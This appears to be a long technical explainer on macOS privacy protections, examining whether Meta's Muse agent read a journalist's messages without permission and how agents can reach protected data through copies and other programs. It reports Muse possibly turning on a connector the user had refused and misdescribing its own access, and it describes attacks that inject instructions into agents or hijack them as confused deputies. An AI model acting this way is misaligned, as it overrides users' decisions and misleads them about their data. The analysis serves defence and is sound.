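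Someone also asked Meta how Muse could have Full Disk Access and avoid reading messages when any other app with that permission can read them. The press office repeated its earlier statement word for word. The obvious answer would have been that Muse's code checks the connector before it opens the database. That design would have been reasonable, but by describing it Meta would have conceded that a bug could defeat the check.

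Meta's reputation made its denial harder to accept. Cadena 3 reports that a New Mexico jury had just found that the company misled users about its data practices. That finding gives little reason to doubt the macOS restriction, which Apple enforces, but more reason to want evidence about the connector, for which users have only Meta's word.

### Tests by other developers

Two Mac developers checked parts of Meta's account. The first, Manton Reece, makes Micro.blog, a blogging service with a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside the app sandbox. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), he describes adding test code to his app that tried to read the Messages database on his own Mac. macOS blocked the attempt, and he concluded that Meta could not override this block without Full Disk Access.

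Reece then tested whether Muse could have read the database indirectly, by sending commands to another app that already had Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. When he built a prototype, macOS prompted him to confirm that his app could control Terminal. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

The first test is strong evidence about how macOS normally behaves, and it agrees with what is known about TCC. The second is less conclusive because the prompt was for Automation, which needs approval only once. If Aten had agreed to such a request from Muse in its first days, later commands would have run without another prompt. Reece also tried only one way of borrowing access. Still, he did not have to rely on Meta's statements, and he remained "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the Messages database without permission.

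The other developer, Jeff Johnson, installed Muse itself in a macOS virtual machine, a simulated Mac running inside a real one. According to his findings, quoted in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), Muse opened the Full Disk Access page in System Settings when first launched, but the user still had to grant the permission by hand, as with any other app.

Johnson argues that if Muse uploaded Aten's Messages database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, and that "there's no other plausible explanation". Any other explanation would require a previously unknown security hole in macOS. In a separate post, he accuses Aten of refusing to admit, even to himself, that he granted the access.

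His recording shows that Muse leads new users to the permission, which makes an accidental or forgotten grant easier to imagine, but it can't show what Aten clicked. Proof of Full Disk Access alone doesn't establish Meta's account, because Meta says that Aten must have turned on the connector too. Neither Reece's tests nor Johnson's conclusion about Full Disk Access addresses who turned it on.

### Testing the explanations

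#### A forgotten or misunderstood grant

Tsai, who develops Mac apps that need Full Disk Access, thinks that Muse requested the permission and that Aten either doesn't remember granting it or didn't understand what he was doing. This fits Johnson's recording and the blocked read in Reece's test. It is also plausible for a Mac used to try out agents, since agent makers often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access.

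Tsai's description of the process makes the mistake more understandable. Since macOS shows no alert for Full Disk Access, each app supplies its own instructions, and Tsai finds Apple's wording in System Settings unclear. A tester who has gone through this process for five other agents may well not remember doing it for a sixth.

Aten's denial and Muse's absence from the list both count against this explanation. Turning off an app's switch normally leaves the app in the list, so Aten would also have had to remove Muse's entry, or have overlooked it. But the list shows only the current settings, so even if Muse was missing when he looked, it may have been there a week earlier.

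#### A grant that Aten later withdrew

Heer thinks Aten's second column suggests that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read Messages data afterward. Heer stresses that Aten doesn't say this explicitly, and Heer finds the order of events confusing. He says macOS may have a security problem if this reading is correct.

A simpler possibility is that Muse copied messages while it had permission and used the copy afterwards. Withdrawing a permission doesn't delete what an app has already collected. Another is that the app kept its access for a while because it was still running.

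These possibilities lead to different predictions. If Muse used an old copy, it had access only to messages that reached the Mac before Aten withdrew the permission. If it was still running and had kept its access, it could also read later messages, but only until it next quit. If it could still read new messages after a restart with the permission off, Heer's suspicion of macOS would be worth taking seriously. Testing these predictions requires the times of the Robles conversation, the withdrawal and the restart.

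#### Access inherited from another program

Other programs on a Mac used for testing agents may well have had Full Disk Access. If Aten had started Muse's code from a terminal with that permission, macOS could have attributed Muse's file requests to the terminal. Muse would then not have needed its own entry in the list, which is the main point in favor of this explanation.

But Muse is a desktop app, and if Aten opened it in the usual way, macOS would have treated it as responsible for its own requests. Sending commands to Terminal would have triggered the prompt that Reece saw, so that explanation still requires Aten to have given an approval and forgotten it. Tom's Hardware reports that users also found Muse can run terminal commands on the server that hosts it. Those commands run on Meta's computer and don't get the permissions of a terminal on the Mac.

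Another agent could also have left a copy of the Messages database in an unprotected folder. Muse could have read that copy without Full Disk Access, and the row numbers would have been the same. This would reconcile much of Aten's account with Reece's tests. It is possible but unlikely, because Muse would also have had to find the copy and treat it as a source of messages.

#### A fault in macOS

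A fault in TCC could explain how Muse read messages with the permission off and no entry in the list. This explanation fits Aten's memory most closely, but nothing else in the case supports it. Reece's direct read failed as it should, and a flaw that an ordinary app could trigger by accident would probably have affected other users and apps.

*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces Apple's announcement of 2 October, in which the company complains that developers use Full Disk Access without users' full understanding. Apple doesn't mention a way to bypass the permission. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the announcement doesn't name Muse and a company may not disclose a flaw until it has fixed it.

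#### A misleading or faulty setting in Muse

Aten may have granted Full Disk Access during setup, perhaps thinking Muse needed it for documents, and then declined to connect Messages. If the connector was on anyway, because of a bug or a default he didn't notice, Muse could have read chat.db without any failure in macOS. This explanation fits Aten's statement that he had refused the connection and later found it enabled, as well as Johnson's conclusion and Wardle's warning.

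It would still mean that Aten was wrong about Full Disk Access, at least for part of the period. But a user who lets an app read files and refuses to let it read messages has given a clear instruction, even if macOS can't enforce it. Muse would have gone against Aten's decision, and Meta's statement that he must have opted in would be false.

This explanation relies mainly on Aten's own account of what he clicked and saw. If he forgot granting Full Disk Access, he could also have forgotten turning on the connector.

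#### A wrong report by the agent

Meta says Muse described its own access incorrectly, and Reece also calls the notification story a hallucination. This explains why Aten's first investigation went wrong, but not how Muse got information about the iPhone conversation. If the row number also came from one of Muse's replies, it could be wrong too. The suggestion would then be the only sign that Muse had read the messages, and Muse might have got the information in it through some other app or permission.

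Because Singleton's correction ruled out notifications, Meta needs another explanation for how details from the Robles thread reached Muse. A database sync is the obvious candidate, and saying "he must have opted in" comes close to accepting it. Meta could confirm or rule out a sync by checking what its servers received, without knowing anything about Aten's Mac.

Aten most probably granted Full Disk Access and then forgot or misunderstood that he had. The evidence doesn't favour either the possibility that he turned the connector on himself or the possibility that it came on against his wishes. Johnson treats the Full Disk Access grant as settling the dispute, but Aten's complaint that Muse ignored his refusal could be justified even if he is wrong about the grant.

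### Evidence that could settle it

Volný concludes that nobody can choose between the explanations without an independent forensic examination or a repeat of the incident. Reece also doubts that the incident can be reconstructed. But some of the necessary records probably existed, and Meta holds several of them.

TCC's entry for Muse would show whether the app had Full Disk Access. If Aten removed Muse from the list, its entry may also be gone, but a backup from mid-September might contain an older version. The system log could also show whether TCC allowed or refused Muse's requests, if someone saved it before macOS deleted the old entries. A recorded approval for Muse before 19 September would show that Aten's memory is wrong on this point. If the records show refusals throughout the period but Muse still read the messages, that would suggest a fault in macOS or access through another program.

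Muse's files on the Mac mini could show where the sync began, when it ran and what row it reached. They would also show whether the number 187,462 came from ordinary syncing code or appeared only in a reply. If the bookmark started at row 1, Aten was right that Muse had gone through his history.

Meta's servers should have the rest of the evidence. At launch, the company advertised an audit trail for Muse and a system called Sentinel that supervises the agent. If the audit trail covers changes to connectors, it should show when the Messages connector was turned on and perhaps whether a person or the software did it. Upload records could show how many messages left the Mac. With Aten's consent, Meta could give these records to an independent examiner without publishing any of his conversations. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026),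 a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, similarly argues that Meta should contact Aten to find out how this could have happened, and not merely deny it.

Without any records from September, a tester could still install that month's version of Muse on a clean Mac, grant Full Disk Access, decline to connect Messages, and watch whether the connector turns on or the app opens chat.db. The version matters because Meta could have changed the app after Aten complained. If Muse read chat.db in that state, the test would confirm a fault on Meta's side. Finding no such access would be weaker evidence, because the fault might appear only after an update or an unusual sequence of clicks.

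## Copies of protected data in indexes, notifications and synced databases

TCC stops an app without permission from opening chat.db, but a message in that database is usually stored elsewhere on the Mac too. macOS may record its text in a notification, Spotlight can index it, Time Machine backs it up, and an agent that summarises it may save the summary. Whether another app can read one of these derived copies depends on where the copy is stored and whether it is encrypted, not on the permission that protects the original.

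### Why the permission does not follow the data

When an app tries to open a file, TCC applies the rules for the file's path without inspecting its contents. A year of Alice's texts in a file called notes.txt therefore gets whatever protection the folder has. According to The Eclectic Light Company, TCC's folder controls apply only to reading, so an app needs only ordinary Unix permissions to write a file, even into Documents. TCC therefore lets an app with Full Disk Access read the messages and save them in a folder that other apps can open.

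Protected data can end up in an unprotected file without any bad intent. Glama's *imessage-mcp* documents an open-source tool that lets AI assistants search a user's messages. The tool opens the message database, chat.db, in read-only mode, but it can also export messages, and one example in the documentation writes the last 1,000 to an ordinary file called messages.json. The instructions for running the tool in Docker, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, include copying chat.db to a folder that Docker can reach. If Alice keeps either copy in a new folder directly under her home folder, any unsandboxed app she runs can probably read it without an alert.

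Encryption still protects a file after it has been copied. According to Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026), a report by security researchers, Signal keeps its messages in an encrypted database and stores the key in the macOS keychain, so someone who copies the database still needs the key. Messages, Notes, Safari and WhatsApp leave their local data unencrypted because the macOS security model is meant to keep other programs from reaching it. That protection ends when the data leaves its protected folder, so anyone who obtains a copy of chat.db, the Messages database, can open it with standard SQLite software.

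### The notification database

When a text arrives, macOS shows a banner and records the notification in a database. 9to5Mac's *Apple addresses privacy concerns around Notification Center database in macOS Sequoia* describes this database as a temporary plain-text log of every notification the Mac receives. The log can include messages from iMessage, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

In macOS 14 and earlier, the notification database was in a folder under /private/var/folders that TCC did not protect, so an app that could not open chat.db could still read recent messages there. It would have found only what the notifications displayed, which excludes Alice's own replies and anything older than the log. But the one file combined messages from several apps that store their data separately.

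In macOS 15 (Sequoia), released in September 2024, Apple moved the database to a group container, a folder that TCC protects and that apps from the same developer can share. Heise's *Security risk notifications* reports that the security researcher Csaba Fitzl spotted the move in a test version and thought it had taken Apple four years.

Tenable's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-40838* (2024), repeats Apple's description of the fix as "moving sensitive data to a protected location" and gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.3 out of 10. Flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a malicious app already on the computer usually get low scores. These scores are less reassuring for agents, because users install agents on purpose, and an agent may look through any folder it can open while searching for an answer.

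The move also weakens Muse's first explanation of how it knew about Jason Aten's conversation, because on macOS 15 or later Muse would have needed permission to read notifications from this database too.

### ChatGPT's conversation store

On 2 July 2024, engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that ChatGPT's new Mac app was storing users' conversations in plain text (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). He had checked where the app kept its data because he wondered why OpenAI had opted out of the app sandbox. The conversations were in a folder inside ~/Library/Application Support that other unsandboxed apps could read without an alert.

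Pereira Vieito wrote a small app, ChatGPTStealer, that displayed the conversations in its own window. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text Prior to Latest Update* (2024) reports that Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, got it to work. Peters could also read his conversations just by changing a file's name.

The folder could contain much more than the user had typed on the Mac. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac App Stored Conversation History Outside the Sandbox* reports that its writer had installed the app and signed in, but not yet used it for a conversation, when he found his entire ChatGPT history in the folder. Conversations from a phone or a browser, until then stored on OpenAI's servers, were now files that other programs on his Mac could read.

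OpenAI quickly released an update that encrypts the stored chats (9to5Mac, 2024). INCIBE's *Vulnerabilidad en OpenAI ChatGPT (CVE-2024-40594)* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists versions before 5 July 2024 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 2.3 out of 10.

#### Whether encryption was the right fix

*ChatGPT Privacy and Mac Sandbox Containers* (2024) collects reactions from several Mac developers who thought the coverage had focused on the wrong problem. Nick Heer argued that the real risk came from storing the conversations in an unprotected location, not from storing them in plain text. The conversations would have had the protection that macOS 14 introduced if they had been in a sandbox container.

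The post's author found a gap in that protection. He wrote a test app that read files in many sandboxed apps' containers without macOS asking for permission. He concluded that macOS protected only the containers of apps installed after the upgrade to macOS 14. ChatGPT was new and required macOS 14, so sandboxing it would have protected all its users.

Miguel Arroz doubted that encryption would help much, because the app has to keep the key somewhere, and malware might be able to get it from the keychain. Jeff Johnson, who later tested Muse, called the affair "much ado about nothing". He wrote that very little app data on a Mac is encrypted while the Mac is running, and that unsandboxed malware has countless other ways to do harm.

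Both objections are valid for malware. But an agent that is only looking for information is unlikely to hunt for a decryption key, though it might well open a readable text file that matches its search. Encryption prevents this accidental reading, even if a determined thief could get past it.

#### The same folder after macOS 27

A store of ChatGPT conversations can reveal more now than in 2024, because it may include text that the Messages plugin took from chat.db.

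Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *macOS 27 Golden Gate Release Notes* (2026). The new version strengthens the protection of app data. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that when an app tries to open another developer's container, macOS now refuses by default instead of asking the user, who has to allow the access in Privacy & Security. Apps from the same developer can still share a container.

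The other change protects selected apps' folders in Application Support, where ChatGPT kept its conversations in 2024. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) describes a new file in XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware protection. The file lists eight apps and specifies which code may read each app's folder. The apps are four browsers (Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox), three cryptocurrency wallets and the chat app Discord. Apple had not explained the file, so this reading of its purpose is partly a guess, though it fits the macOS 27 release notes.

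ChatGPT was not on the list in August 2026. If OpenAI's current app still keeps conversations in Application Support, they depend on OpenAI's encryption for protection, unless Apple has since added the app to the list. Apple can add apps through an XProtect update, without a new version of macOS.

### Sploitlight and Apple Intelligence's caches

Spotlight, the Mac's search feature, has to read files before it can search their contents. For some file types it relies on plug-ins called importers, such as the Outlook importer that makes emails searchable. Importers can read files that TCC protects, so macOS confines each one tightly and lets it read only the file that Spotlight is indexing at that moment.

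Microsoft (2025) found that a malicious importer could get around this confinement and pass the contents of a protected file to an outside program that had no permission to read the file. Microsoft named the flaw Sploitlight and demonstrated it on the Downloads and Pictures folders. An attacker first had to get code running on the Mac to use it.

The Pictures folder proved especially revealing because it contains databases that Microsoft attributes to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. They could disclose:

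- where and when the user took each photo or video, which might be enough to reconstruct the user's movements
- the faces that the software had recognised, sometimes with names from the user's contacts
- albums, including who takes part in shared ones
- labels such as "beach" or "document", and earlier searches in the Photos app
- details of recently deleted photos and videos

A photo database may link each face in a picture of five people at a table to a contact, even though the picture itself doesn't contain their names. A derived copy like this can be more sensitive than the original because it includes the results of software analysis.

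Face tags and other details sync through iCloud, so an attacker on Alice's Mac could also learn about photos on her iPhone. Microsoft says an attacker could obtain other Apple Intelligence caches just as easily, including email summaries and notes written with ChatGPT. But almost all the detail it published is about the photo databases, so the evidence for the other caches is weaker.

Apple fixed the flaw on 31 March 2025 in macOS 15.4, almost four months before Microsoft described it publicly on 28 July. In its advisory, Apple called the flaw "a logging issue" that it had resolved with "improved data redaction", according to SecurityWeek's *Sploitlight*.

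Before Sploitlight, Apple had already closed one leak from Spotlight importers, which Fitzl had reported. In September 2025, after Sploitlight, Wardle's *[0day] From Spotlight to Apple Intelligence* showed that an importer on macOS 26 could still leak protected data through another channel, using a weakness he had first described in 2018. He targeted a system database that logs the user's activity.

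Wardle notes several limits to his finding. The attacker must already be on the Mac, and macOS displays a notification when someone installs an importer, though malware can suppress it. Spotlight no longer seems to re-index some sensitive files regularly. The channel is also so slow that his demonstration read only the first 64 bytes of the database, and copying several gigabytes that way is probably impractical. He still expects researchers to find better channels, because Spotlight must read protected files to index them. He suggests that Apple at least require importers to pass its malware check, and perhaps block them until the user approves.

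An ordinary agent has no reason to install a malicious importer. The danger is greater with an agent that runs commands, because a hidden instruction might cause it to install one.

Apple's own assistant now makes further copies. Apple's release notes for macOS 27, reproduced by 9to5Mac, describe a new Siri AI in Spotlight that can search the user's messages, mail and photos. Users can return to past conversations with Siri, which sync through iCloud. If Alice asks Siri what Bob wrote and the answer quotes him, the synced conversation may put a second copy of his words on her other devices.

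### Windows Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen, called snapshots, so that users can search for things they have seen. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for AI tasks. A snapshot can copy anything on the screen, including an email, a medical form or a private message. Encrypting a messaging app's database doesn't prevent this, because the app has to display the text for the user to read it.

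#### The 2024 design and its replacement

The first version of Recall kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. The researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool called TotalRecall to show how easily an attacker could extract the contents. Microsoft put the feature on hold in June 2024, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes the redesign. Recall stays off unless the user turns it on. Windows encrypts every snapshot, and the keys work only inside an enclave, a part of memory that even administrators and the core of Windows cannot read. The user has to sign in with Windows Hello to search the snapshots, using a face or fingerprint, with a PIN as a fallback.

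Microsoft also reduced what Recall copies. Recall doesn't save private browsing in supported browsers, and it tries to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Users can exclude apps and websites, limit how long Recall keeps snapshots, and delete everything from a given app or period. Microsoft relaunched the feature in April 2025.

#### The 2026 test

Hagenah tested the new design with a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded, which became public in April 2026. TechSpot reports that it runs in a standard user account, needs no administrator rights and leaves the encryption intact. After the user signs in to Recall and the enclave decrypts the requested snapshots, Windows sends them to a separate program that displays them, and the tool intercepts them there.

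According to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, the tool can keep intercepting data after the user closes Recall. Without any sign-in, it could also obtain the latest screenshot and some information about the database, and delete the whole collection.

Hagenah calls the enclave "rock solid", PC Gamer reports, and says the problem is the decision to send decrypted content outside it. Microsoft does not consider his finding a vulnerability. This is consistent with its position in 2024, when it classified the Recall interface as "untrusted" and said the enclave would release only what the user requested.

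According to the same description, sign-ins would also expire, to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with the user. Hagenah's tool does ride along, and if it can continue after the user closes Recall, the time limit protects users less than they might expect.

The redesign is still a large improvement. In 2024, an attacker could take the whole collection from an unencrypted database, but most of it now stays locked until the user signs in. However, an agent on a Windows PC normally runs in the user's account, as Hagenah's tool does. An agent controlled by a hidden instruction or a malicious update could wait for the user to open Recall.

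### From the phone to the Mac through Messages in iCloud

Apple's Messages in iCloud keeps the same message history on all of a person's devices. According to Glama, when it is off on a Mac, chat.db contains only the messages that the Mac sent or received while the Messages app was running. When it is on for both the phone and the Mac, it also copies the phone's history into chat.db. The first sync of more than 100,000 messages may take one or two days.

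Syncing messages to a Mac lets any Mac app with Full Disk Access read conversations that no iPhone app can get permission to read. Suppose Alice has eight years of messages on her phone and buys a Mac mini to try out agents. She signs in with her Apple account and turns on Messages in iCloud. Two days later, an agent with Full Disk Access on the Mac mini may be able to read all eight years, even if she has never sent a text from that computer.

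The documentation for imessage-mcp presents turning on Messages in iCloud as a normal part of setup for people with several devices. A user who wants an agent to see less can leave it off on the Mac where the agent runs. This keeps the phone's older history out of chat.db regardless of the agent's settings, although an agent with the Accessibility permission might be able to turn the sync on. Turning it off later is less effective because messages that have already reached the Mac may remain there.

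The diagram on Glama's page shows data passing from chat.db through the tool to the user's AI app and then to an AI provider. The page's promise that "your messages stay on your Mac" therefore holds only for the tool itself, which makes no network connections. An optional safe mode withholds the text of messages and gives the assistant only details such as counts, dates and contact names. This app-enforced limit is off by default.

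### One message in eight places

Suppose Bob texts Alice on Monday that he lands at 18:40 on Friday and needs the code for her alarm. Alice has an iPhone and a Mac running macOS 27, and she uses Messages in iCloud and Time Machine. Her agent has Full Disk Access and stores its conversations and memories on its maker's servers. On Tuesday she asks it to summarise Bob's messages, and it saves a note that Bob arrives on Friday. On Wednesday she revokes Full Disk Access and restarts the agent.

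| Copy | What guards it | Does Full Disk Access cover it? | Does revoking remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the iPhone | iOS, which offers apps no permission to read it | No | No |
| iCloud | Alice's Apple account | No, only the copy that reaches the Mac | No |
| chat.db on the Mac | TCC | Yes | No, but the agent can't open the file any more |
| Notification store | TCC, since macOS 15 | Very probably | No, but the agent loses access, and macOS keeps the record only for a time |
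| Search index | Restrictions on Spotlight's files and importers | Probably, at least in part | No, but the agent loses any access that came from the permission |
| Time Machine backup | TCC | Yes, while the backup disk is connected | No, but the agent can't open the backup any more |
| The agent's server copy | The company's security and Alice's login | No | No, Alice has to delete the conversation |
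| The agent's memory | The company's security and the agent's settings | No | No, Alice has to delete the note |

The entry for the search index is the least certain, because Apple doesn't publish a full list of the locations that Full Disk Access opens.

Revoking the permission stops the agent from reading the protected files on the Mac, which is most of what Alice can achieve with a macOS setting, but it deletes none of the eight copies. The agent can still use the copies on its maker's servers. If she asks on Thursday when Bob is coming, it can answer from its memory of what it read on Tuesday, without opening chat.db, and she might wrongly conclude that the revocation failed. A better test would be to ask about a message that arrived after she revoked the permission.

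If Alice deletes Bob's message from all her devices, Monday's backup may still contain a version of chat.db that includes it. If she grants the agent Full Disk Access again months later, perhaps so that it can sort her documents, the agent could read the deleted message in the backup.

After the revocation, an app also keeps access to any file that Alice dragged onto it, and according to Mysk, macOS offers users no supported way to withdraw that access. If Alice once dragged a file of exported messages into her terminal, commands she runs there can still read the file after the terminal loses Full Disk Access.

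To remove what the agent has kept, Alice should first revoke the permission, so that it can't collect more, and then delete its conversations, memories and any exported files. The order matters less for the files on her Mac, which she can check herself. She has to rely on the company to delete the copies on its servers, and it may keep deleted text for a period set by its policy.

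## Programs that use another program's access

An agent without Full Disk Access can sometimes read chat.db itself, not just a copy, through another program that has the permission. It may inherit that program's access, since macOS attributes an agent's requests to the app that started it. It may also get that program to fetch the data. Other programs can also use an agent's access. In September 2026, researchers showed that malware with no permissions of its own could use those of Muse and ChatGPT.

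### Starting an agent from a terminal

Suppose Alice once gave Terminal Full Disk Access so that macos-messages could print her message history. Months later, she tries a new agent by typing its name into a Terminal window.

1. Terminal passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets what she types.
2. The shell starts Node, a runtime that executes JavaScript, and Node loads the agent's script.
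3. The agent tries to open chat.db.
4. macOS follows the attribution chain from Node back to Terminal, and TCC finds Terminal's Full Disk Access.
5. The file opens without an alert.

The agent doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list, so Alice could check System Settings and wrongly conclude that it can't read her messages. Any command the agent starts usually also gets Terminal's access. Alice can't withdraw the permission from the agent alone, because turning it off for Terminal also stops macos-messages from working. If the agent runs in a code editor's built-in terminal pane, the editor's permissions apply instead.

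### Why a permission for Node covers every script

If Alice tries to avoid this by giving the permission to Node instead of Terminal, macOS still can't distinguish one script from another when the same copy of Node runs both.

OpenClaw's documentation gives this warning about Accessibility, the permission to control other apps. It advises users to treat a "node" entry in System Settings as a permission for the whole runtime, and to avoid granting it unless they trust every script and package they run with it. It tells users who granted it by accident to remove the entry and give the permission to a signed app instead.

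The same reasoning applies to Full Disk Access, with worse consequences for private data. JavaScript programs often depend on dozens or hundreds of packages written by other people. If Alice gives Node this permission so her agent can work, and later uses the same copy of Node to run a small picture-resizing tool, a malicious package in that tool may be able to read her messages.

The permission covers only one installation of Node, and a Mac used for programming may have several. It can also stop working after an upgrade, so OpenClaw tells users to check permissions again when they replace Node. Someone who doesn't know why the agent stopped working may well grant the permission to another program.

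### Why an agent can lose access in the background

Many people want their agent to keep running after they close the terminal. OpenClaw's background service, the Gateway, can run as a LaunchAgent, a program that macOS starts automatically for a user. A LaunchAgent has no terminal above it in the attribution chain, so it doesn't get the terminal's permissions.

ClawKit's *Resolving iMessage FDA and Silent Send Issues in OpenClaw*, a third-party troubleshooting page, reports that the Gateway can't read the Messages database, chat.db, when it runs as a LaunchAgent, but may be able to when the user starts it by hand from a terminal with Full Disk Access. That access belongs to the terminal app. A user's session has no such permission, so ClawKit's explanation that LaunchAgents don't inherit the session's Full Disk Access is misleading.

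OpenClaw's documentation describes the same pattern for local network access. On macOS 15 and later, a command that reaches devices on the local network from Terminal can fail when the Gateway, OpenClaw's background service, runs it. macOS may block the connection without showing an alert, and the error, "No route to host", looks like an ordinary network problem. The documentation therefore warns that a successful test in Terminal doesn't show what the Gateway can do.

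The table shows which program's permissions normally apply to the same agent.

| How the agent starts | Whose permissions normally apply |
|---|---|
| Alice types a command in Terminal | Terminal's |
| She types it in a code editor's terminal pane | The editor's |
| macOS starts it as a LaunchAgent that runs Node directly | Node's |
| A signed Mac app starts it as a helper | The Mac app's |

ClawKit's quick fix is to run the Gateway from a terminal with Full Disk Access. This probably works, but it brings back the original problem: every other command in that terminal can then read the messages too. For a lasting solution, ClawKit recommends packaging the background program as an app that opens at login. macOS can then recognise it as a separate program, and Alice can give it Full Disk Access without giving the same access to Terminal or Node.

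OpenClaw users can avoid the permission for ordinary documents by moving the files an agent needs into its workspace, a folder inside their home folder that the agent can read without consent for Desktop, Documents or Downloads. Other unsandboxed programs can probably read that folder too, so it is a poor place to keep an exported message history.

### How OpenClaw asks for permissions

OpenClaw's Mac app checks permissions when a tool needs them. If one is missing, the tool stops with an error that identifies the Mac and the missing permission, and the user sees a card in the conversation with a button for granting it. After the user grants the permission, the agent waits for them to confirm before it repeats the command.

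The OpenClaw app distinguishes between a permission the user has refused, one she has not yet decided on, and a feature that is off in OpenClaw itself. It can also detect some permissions that were granted but no longer work. For example, System Settings can show Accessibility as on for OpenClaw when macOS has tied the permission to an older build. The user then has to remove the entry and add the app again.

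OpenClaw needs several macOS permissions to control the computer, including Accessibility and Screen Recording, and its own switch must also be turned on. The agent's rules for approving tools are a further check.

Asking at the moment of use makes it easier for Alice to understand what a permission is for, but she has to decide in the middle of a task she wants finished. If a hidden instruction made the agent call the tool, the permission card could look just like a legitimate one. When Alice turns on a sensitive feature, OpenClaw selects Cancel by default, which helps against careless clicks but doesn't show her why the agent requested the feature.

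### The confused deputy

With inheritance, macOS lets the agent open the file directly. In the other form of the problem, a program with access opens the file itself at the request of someone who has no right to it. Norm Hardy named this form in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*.

Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler saved usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had allowed it to write to any file there. Customers could also choose a file for its debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

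A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. The compiler acted for both the operators and the customer, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a particular write. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records. The macOS Open panel works similarly, because choosing a file also gives the app permission to read it. Full Disk Access works like the compiler's permission, in that the app can open almost any file, regardless of who asked for it.

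### Muse's dictation setting

On 21 September 2026, macOS security expert Patrick Wardle, who later questioned Meta's denial in the Aten case, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. When a user dictated a request, Muse sent the recording to a Meta server for transcription. The server's address was in an undocumented setting, and Xakep's *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026) reports that any process running in the user's account could change the address without further permissions.

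An attacker could replace Meta's address with their own and wait for the user to dictate something. Muse would then send the attacker the recording and an authentication token, which proves to Meta's servers that a request comes from the user's account. The attacker could use the token to read the user's chat history and control the agent. They could also add instructions to the dictated request, and Muse would treat those instructions as the user's own.

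The attack required code already running on the Mac. Arntz (2026) stresses in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* that the flaw could not compromise an otherwise clean computer remotely. However, an attacker might only have to persuade the user to paste a command into Terminal, a common trick known as ClickFix. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* adds that the user had to use dictation and had to have connected Muse to other apps. Connecting other apps seems to have affected how much the attacker could reach more than whether the attack worked, since the token alone gave access to the chat history.

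Wardle's demonstrations used Muse to write malicious files to the disk and take pictures with the Mac's camera. The attack could also reach other devices on the same account. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a hijacked session located a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a Bluetooth scan on it. Xakep adds that Wardle obtained a list of the commands available for a smart home.

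The attack didn't bypass macOS. Muse used permissions that its user had granted, which makes this a clear case of a confused deputy. David Singleton of Meta assured Aten that even a bug in Muse couldn't get past the protections in macOS, but that offers little comfort against an attack that doesn't need to. If a user had given Muse Full Disk Access and turned on the Messages connector, an attacker could presumably have asked Muse for the messages.

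Meta called the flaw a local privilege escalation, meaning that a program already on the computer could gain more rights, and said the practical risk was low. Within a day, it released a fix that removed the setting from the public version of the app, which closed the route Wardle had found. Changing the app doesn't cancel a token that someone has already stolen, so Meta would have had to cancel any stolen tokens on its servers.

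Wardle blamed two design decisions, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*. Meta had left the undocumented settings open to change, and it processed speech in the cloud although recent Macs can process it locally. He considered the second more serious, and he advised users not to install Muse.

### ChatGPT's script interpreter

The flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which OpenAI fixed the same month, was in a more complex defence. The app's several components, all signed by OpenAI, send requests to one another. Before accepting a request, they check the signatures of the processes behind it, to block requests from outside programs.

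One of the components was a script interpreter. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, the Mac security organisation that Wardle founded, found that the interpreter would accept commands from an untrusted source and could inject them into ChatGPT's main process. According to Clubic's *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions*, the check at this stage covered only the parent process and the process that had started it.

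The malicious script got past the check by launching the interpreter three times in succession. This probably worked because each copy started the next, so the third copy, which made the request, had a parent and grandparent that were also validly signed copies of OpenAI's interpreter. The malicious script was one step further back, beyond the processes the check covered.

As with Node, the signature showed who had made the interpreter (OpenAI) but not who had written the commands. If the check had covered one more ancestor process, an attacker could have got around it by launching the interpreter a fourth time.

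As with Muse, the attacker first needed malware on the Mac. The malware could then read all the conversations the ChatGPT app had stored and make the app open a browser or other sensitive apps. macOS treated these as legitimate requests from OpenAI's software, so the user saw no alert. OpenAI had been encrypting stored conversations since 2024, but the encryption presumably didn't help, because the app has to be able to decrypt its own data.

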